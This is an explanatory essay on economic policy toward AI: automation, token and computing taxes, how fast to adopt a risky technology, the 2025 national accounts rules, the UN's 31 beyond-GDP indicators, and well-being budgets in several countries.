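Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a similar starting point. In their model, automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who spend less of it, and this can cause a slump. But if the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before. Keeping everyone employed may require higher inflation at first and later interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily deliver. Fornaro and Wolf therefore also suggest employment subsidies or labour tax cuts.

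Interest rates affect every industry at once. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) models an economy in which AI arrives in only one sector. Restoring full employment in the model requires cutting interest rates by 3.34 percentage points if AI replaces workers, compared with 1.48 points if it makes them more productive. Either cut raises prices in the other sector. Keeping rates low for a long time may also delay workers' moves into jobs that will last.

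An employment subsidy of $31,500 for each worker a firm keeps gives it the same incentive to retain workers as an automation tax of $31,500 for each worker it replaces. The tax raises money for the government instead of costing it money, but it requires officials to decide what counts as an automated job. This is difficult because a firm may stop hiring for ten years while its software takes over the work, without ever dismissing anyone.

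General policy and income support for people who lose their jobs therefore seem the better first response. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the effect requires larger and faster job losses than any so far, and that it may stay too small to detect. Their tax would become more attractive if layoffs spread so quickly that central banks ran out of room to respond.

### Taxes on tokens, computing and profits

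If work moves from people to machines, governments also lose revenue from taxes on wages. According to Faivre and Cen, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider replacing that revenue with taxes on consumption, capital, computing, AI services and tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use. Most of these taxes would raise money without correcting a particular harm.

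| Tax on | How a company could pay less | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Automated jobs | Automate less | Correct lost demand, if it is a real cost |
| Tokens | Give shorter answers | Raise revenue |
| Computing | Use efficient models or move abroad | Mostly raise revenue |
| Profits | Report profits in another country | Raise revenue |
| Consumers' spending on AI | Charge consumers less | Raise revenue |
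| Company shares, once | Very little | Share the gains |

A token tax charges the same for a fraudulent email as for medical advice of the same length. If the tax is a fixed sum per token, it also becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10 per cent to the price when those tokens cost $10, but doubles it when they cost $1. If businesses have to pay the tax, it also discourages useful research, such as a drug company's search for new medicines. A tax on consumers' final purchases avoids that problem.

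A tax on computing would be a poor way to charge for pollution, for the same reason as the computing permits described earlier. It would be a slightly better way to charge for accidents, because the most capable models need a great deal of computing. But the same number of chips can train a model that forecasts storms or one that designs viruses, so a government worried about accidents would do better to require insurance.

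Raising revenue is still a legitimate aim, and a tax that companies cannot avoid by changing their behavior suits it well. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, payable in shares of large AI companies, to start a public wealth fund. If companies believe the tax will happen only once, it should barely affect how they build or use AI. Faivre and Cen add that revenue from AI taxes could pay for inspectors, whom governments struggle to hire away from the industry. In the United States, Congress can also pass tax measures with a simple majority, while most other laws on AI would need 60 votes in the Senate.

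Existing taxes already favour machines in some ways. An American employer pays 7.65 per cent in payroll tax on most wages but no payroll tax on software that does the same work. South Korea's "robot tax" was a cut in its tax credit for investment in automation, and Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that it may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. Governments can remove such a bias without estimating the harm from automation.

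### When slower adoption is worth its cost

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) ask in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. The answer depends on what people can learn by waiting and on whether they can undo a mistake.

Suppose a use of AI brings $10 billion of benefits a year for 20 years, with a 1 in 10 chance that it also does $25 billion of harm a year. A small trial would show within a year whether it does this harm. Ignoring discounting, the expected net benefits are as follows.

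| | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, and stop after a year if it proves harmful | $178.5 billion |
| Wait a year for the trial, then adopt only if it is safe | $171 billion |
| Adopt now, with no way to stop | $150 billion |

Waiting costs more than it saves if society can later stop using the technology, but is worth $21 billion if it can't. Customer service software can probably be stopped, because a company can switch it off and hire people again. A model whose code anyone can download can't be, since its maker cannot recall the copies.

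In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is usually best to adopt a technology slowly at first, then faster as evidence of its safety builds up. Slower adoption can be better when a technology improves faster, because a more powerful technology could do more damage. Companies tend to adopt too fast because they don't bear all of the damage. A company that waits for the results of a trial also gives up sales, while its rivals can learn from the trial without paying for it.

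In the model, a single tax or limit on all uses of AI helps but generally isn't enough, because the danger differs between industries. A regulator could allow AI to translate novels immediately but bar it from controlling power grids until trials showed it was safe there.

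## Changing the statistics: the 2025 accounting rules and the UN's 31 indicators

Taxes and lawsuits can charge for harm without changing how GDP is measured. But many critics want to change the statistics too, because ministers and voters judge the economy by them. In June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council adopted the new international rulebook, the *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), without a vote. Countries are meant to apply the new rules fully by 2030, though nobody can force them to. Separately, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General published 31 indicators in May 2026 for governments to use alongside GDP.

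### Data becomes an investment

The United Nations lists twelve proposed conceptual changes in the new rules, four of which affect gross or net domestic product. One of the most important for technology companies is that data now counts as a produced asset, like machinery or software.

Suppose a social media company sells $100 million of advertising and buys $40 million of goods and services, so its value added is $60 million. It pays staff $10 million to collect and organise data about users. The old rules treated this as a running cost. The new rules also count the data as $10 million of output produced for the company's own use, so its value added is $70 million, although it has sold nothing extra. If it spends more on tracking users, its value added rises again, whether they benefit from the tracking or resent it.

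Data also goes out of date. If $10 million of the company's older data loses its value each year, its value added after depreciation is back to $60 million. For whole economies, the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts likewise expects extra depreciation to cancel much of the extra investment (*Background document to the report of the Intersecretariat Working Group*, 2024).

The new classification of assets also lists artificial intelligence separately within software. This should make it easier to see how much companies invest in AI, but it won't show how the AI affects anyone else.

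### Oil in the ground and smoke in the air

When a country pumps oil, GDP includes the sale but not the loss of oil reserves. The old rules recorded that loss only as a change in the country's assets. Singh (2025) explains that the new rules treat it as a cost of production, much like the wear on a machine. GDP stays the same, but net domestic product falls. Suppose GDP is 100, machines and buildings lose 15 in value, and the country uses up oil worth 20. Net domestic product would be 85 under the old rules and 65 under the new ones.

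Experimental estimates in the IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) approximate this cost by subtracting the extractive industry's entire net operating surplus, roughly its profit after depreciation. That probably subtracts too much, because part of the profit is a normal return on rigs and pipelines.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, often points out that GDP goes up when people destroy a forest or catch too many fish. The new figure for net domestic product partly corrects this by subtracting timber and fish that people take faster than they grow back. But the atmosphere still doesn't count as an asset, so the figure subtracts the coal a mine extracts but not the deaths from burning it.

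The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2023), which drafted the changes, also recommended calling growth in net domestic product the "conceptually preferred" measure of economic growth, to be used alongside GDP growth. The two growth rates could differ widely in a country that is building many data centres, because servers wear out quickly. If GDP rises from 100 to 103 while depreciation rises from 16 to 18, net domestic product rises only from 84 to 85, so GDP grows by 3 per cent and net domestic product by 1.2 per cent. GDP will probably remain the headline measure for some time, because statisticians have to estimate depreciation and depletion, and both estimates depend on assumptions about how long assets and natural resources will last.

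Most of the other omissions remain. The working group promised more guidance on valuing unpaid housework and people's skills, but only for accounts separate from the main ones. Neither set of accounts includes Wikipedia's value to its readers.

### Environmental accounts

Environmental accounts supplement the national accounts and follow a separate international standard, the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting, whose central framework dates from 2012. They record, in physical units, how much energy and water each industry uses and how much it emits. They also cover environmental taxes, spending on environmental protection and stocks of resources such as timber. Because they use the same list of industries as the national accounts, readers can compare an industry's emissions with its value added.

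For the coal power station in the earlier example, such accounts would show 10,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide next to $20 million of value added. They would not show the $48 million of harm, because the central framework does not put a price on damage to health. Muller and colleagues had to supply those prices themselves. A second standard, from 2021, covers ecosystems, including services such as flood protection from wetlands. Countries agreed on how to measure ecosystems physically, but gave the chapters on valuing them in money a lower status.

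American statisticians tried to go further in the 1990s. The Bureau of Economic Analysis published trial accounts for oil, coal and other minerals in 1994, and Congress told it to stop until outside experts had reviewed the work. A congressman from West Virginia, a coal-mining state, feared that someone would use such accounts to claim that coal contributed nothing to the country. William Nordhaus led the review, which recommended in 1999 that the work resume. The congressman's fear was plausible, since Muller and colleagues, including Nordhaus, later found that the damage from coal power exceeded its value added.

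### The 31 indicators

*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, leaves GDP as it is and proposes indicators to publish next to it. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030, and many countries therefore already collect the data for them.

| Component | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles (peace, human rights, respect for the planet) | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
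| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | The richest 1 per cent's share of wealth, women's pay compared with men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Environmental assets, trust in other people, young people without work or training |

The last component covers five kinds of capital (produced, human, social, institutional and natural). It keeps them separate because the experts worried that a new motorway could mask the loss of a forest in a single total for wealth.

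The UN's experts write that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic", since AI could bring mass unemployment and new weapons as well as faster growth. But none of their 31 indicators is specifically about AI. The nearest is the share of people with computing skills, which they admit shows little about who gains and who is harmed. They also accept that much of the value of free digital services will stay outside GDP even under the 2025 rules, but do not propose an estimate like GDP-B to fill the gap. They mention open-source software only as a possible future measure of how countries affect one another.

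The indicators would register the harms and benefits in the earlier cases very unevenly.

| Case | Indicators most likely to change | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke from coal power | Fine particles in cities, healthy life expectancy | Which industry caused it |
| Carbon dioxide | Total emissions and emissions per person | The harm each tonne does |
| Oil spills | Environmental assets | What people would pay to prevent the damage |
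| Wikipedia and free software | None directly | Nearly all of the benefit |
| Compulsive use of social media | Life satisfaction, loneliness | How much of the change social media caused |
| Democratic decline | Trust in people, confidence in the civil service | Elections, courts and the press |
| Jobs lost to AI | Unemployment and underemployment | Whether AI was the cause |
| A possible AI disaster | None | The risk, until it happens |

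The pollution indicators have the best data because scientists can measure pollution directly. Even so, in early 2026 the newest worldwide figures for fine particles were from 2019. Several of the indicators have an average delay of two to four years, whereas GDP comes out every quarter. A minister who cleaned up a city's air could therefore easily leave office before the indicator improved.

Compulsive use would be much harder to see. In Allcott's experiment, leaving Facebook raised people's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The UN's indicator of life satisfaction comes from a Gallup survey in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. Answers typically have a standard deviation of about 2, so an effect of the same size would be 0.18 points. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people a year in most countries, and with samples that small, chance alone can change the average by up to about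 0.18 points from one year to the next. If everyone in a country left Facebook and gained as much as the people in the experiment, the change in the indicator would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance. The survey also leaves out children under 15.

The list is weakest on democratic decline. A government could close newspapers and jail its opponents without directly changing any of the 31 figures. Confidence in the civil service is a poor substitute, since people in some autocracies report high confidence. The two human rights indicators cover discrimination and partner violence against women. The experts say that abuses such as torture cannot meaningfully be reduced to numbers and need other kinds of monitoring. That may be true of torture, but several research groups already rate countries' elections and press freedom every year. Those ratings may be missing because many of the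 people the experts consulted warned them against politically sensitive indicators.

### One number, several or none

In a set of 31 indicators, some will usually rise while others fall. This happens in Britain, which publishes 59 measures of well-being a year and seven each quarter. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports that GDP per head was higher than both one year and five years earlier. But people rated their own health worse, a larger share of young people were without work, education or training, and about one person in four still trusted the government. A reader can't tell from these figures whether the country as a whole was better off.

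The UN's experts could not agree on a single headline figure, but they described two possibilities. The simpler one adjusts household income per person for inequality. The other also lowers the result where health, the environment or another part of life falls short of a benchmark.

Both require someone to decide how much each thing matters. Suppose country A has a higher average income than country B but is less equal. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has everything. One way to adjust for inequality is to multiply each country's average income by (1 − its Gini) ÷ (1 − a reference Gini), here 0.36. Multiplying by the square root of that ratio instead makes the adjustment smaller.

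| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $40,000 | $34,000 |
| Gini index | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Income after the full adjustment | $36,900 | $37,200 |
| Income after the gentler adjustment | $38,400 | $35,600 |

B scores higher under the first formula and A under the second. The right formula depends on how much one objects to inequality, and statisticians have no special authority on that. The UN avoids the argument in its own Human Development Index by giving income, health and education equal weight, which the experts call "essentially arbitrary". They would rather base the weights on people's preferences, for example by studying how much income and health each contribute to life satisfaction. But that research covers only a few parts of life, and it would not settle whose preferences count.

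GDP also has weights, but they come from prices, so no committee has to choose them. A dollar spent on cigarettes counts the same as a dollar spent on schoolbooks.

### The negotiations at the UN

Governments began discussing the report on the day it came out, 7 May 2026, with Guyana and Spain leading the talks. After more than 160 submissions, Spain circulated an elements paper, a summary of what a deal might contain, on 4 September. According to the United Nations (2026), the paper describes a limited set of comparable indicators that each country could adapt. Opinion was still split over whether to have no headline number, a few or a single index. The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. It would not require any country to publish the indicators or act on them.

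Much of the disagreement is about money. Countries can lose access to cheap development loans as their income per person rises, even if they are still exposed to hurricanes or have many poor people. According to the UN transcript of the May meeting, a group of middle-income countries wanted the new indicators to help decide who gets such loans. New Zealand, also speaking for Canada and Australia, said this should not be their main purpose because other indices already exist for it. Pakistan asked how the indicators would be weighed if they affected finance. It also objected that indicators such as emissions per person could hold back countries that had done little to cause climate change.

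Better indicators may not bring in much private money either. George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme told a UN event in July that new metrics would not reveal new capital markets, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows the talks.

### Does it matter what governments measure?

The case for new indicators draws heavily on the work of a commission that the French president Nicolas Sarkozy set up in 2008 under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. In its 2009 report, the commission argued that what governments measure affects what they do, so flawed measures lead to bad decisions. Ministers who see only production figures, for example, will favour policies that raise production. The commission preferred several indicators to one, and compared combining well-being and sustainability in a single figure to a car gauge that adds the speed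 to the fuel left in the tank. Stiglitz was also a member of the UN's group, which takes a similar view but wants work on headline figures to continue.

One objection is that GDP already tracks welfare fairly well. *Beyond GDP?* (2016), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, combines consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into one measure of welfare. Across 13 countries, from Malawi to the United States, its correlation with GDP per person was 0.98. Rich countries have mostly used their money to live longer and consume more, so a government that aims for higher GDP will usually raise welfare too.

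The same study found large gaps between GDP and welfare for individual countries. France's GDP per person was about 67 per cent of America's, but its welfare was about 92 per cent, because the French lived longer, worked less and were more equal. The correlation is so high partly because countries differ so much in income. The United States was more than 70 times as rich as Malawi, so a technology that made Americans 5 per cent worse off would hardly affect the correlation. GDP may therefore be a poor guide to whether social media has made Americans better off, even if it is a good guide to whether they live better than Malawians. Jones and Klenow's measure also leaves out political freedom, and it includes pollution only so far as pollution shortens lives.

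A stronger objection is that publishing an indicator doesn't make anyone pay for the damage. If the fine-particle figure gets worse, the owner of the power station pays no more than before. A tax on sulphur gives the owner a reason to install a scrubber, even if he never looks at the statistics.

GDP has so much influence partly because laws and contracts refer to it. Members of the European Union pay into its budget largely according to their national income, and in 2014 the EU asked Britain for an extra £1.7 billion after statisticians revised the figures. This supports Stiglitz and his colleagues up to a point, since the measure did affect a budget, but it did so because a rule tied payments to it. Without such a rule, a new indicator can only influence people who choose to consider it.

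### Whether well-being measures have changed a budget

The UN's experts concede that earlier attempts to go beyond GDP had little political effect. They describe how New Zealand, Ireland, Italy and Britain have built well-being into their budgets, but identify no spending that changed as a result. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari reach a similar conclusion from IISD's work with governments. Statistical offices can assemble many of the figures, but getting ministries to use them in funding decisions is harder.

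New Zealand's government presented its first "wellbeing budget" in 2019. It chose the budget's priorities partly with a Treasury framework that tracked health, housing, the environment and other parts of life. The best-known item was NZ$1.9 billion for mental health, but the government might well have funded this without the framework, because a public inquiry had called for better mental health services the year before. After the 2023 election, a new government stopped using the label.

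Wales went further by passing a law in 2015. Since April 2016 it has required public bodies to work towards seven well-being goals, overseen by an independent commissioner. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, although a planning inspector had recommended it. The law may have helped to stop the road, which the commissioner had opposed. But Drakeford gave the road's cost and the damage to nearby wetlands as his reasons, and he could have rejected it on those grounds without the law.

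The British Treasury has tried a more direct method, putting a price on well-being. Officials use its Green Book to weigh the costs and benefits of a policy. Guidance added in 2021 sets the value of raising one person's life satisfaction by one point for one year, on a scale of 0 to 10, at about £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The bottom of the range comes from the value the government puts on a year of good health, and the top from the link between income and life satisfaction.

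Suppose a limit on notifications raised the life satisfaction of a million teenagers by 0.05 points for a year. The benefit would be 50,000 points, worth £650 million at £13,000 a point, which officials could compare with the cost of the rule. They would first need good evidence for the 0.05-point gain, which a national survey would be unlikely to supply but an experiment like Allcott's might. So far, there is little published evidence that officials have approved or rejected a project because of the £13,000 figure.

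The Green Book also tells officials to put a price on air pollution and carbon dioxide, so a proposal for a new British road has to count harm that GDP leaves out. This is probably closer to what critics of GDP want than a longer list of indicators, and it did not require any change to the national accounts. But the rules apply only to the government's own decisions, so a company that builds a data centre with its own money does not have to do the calculation.
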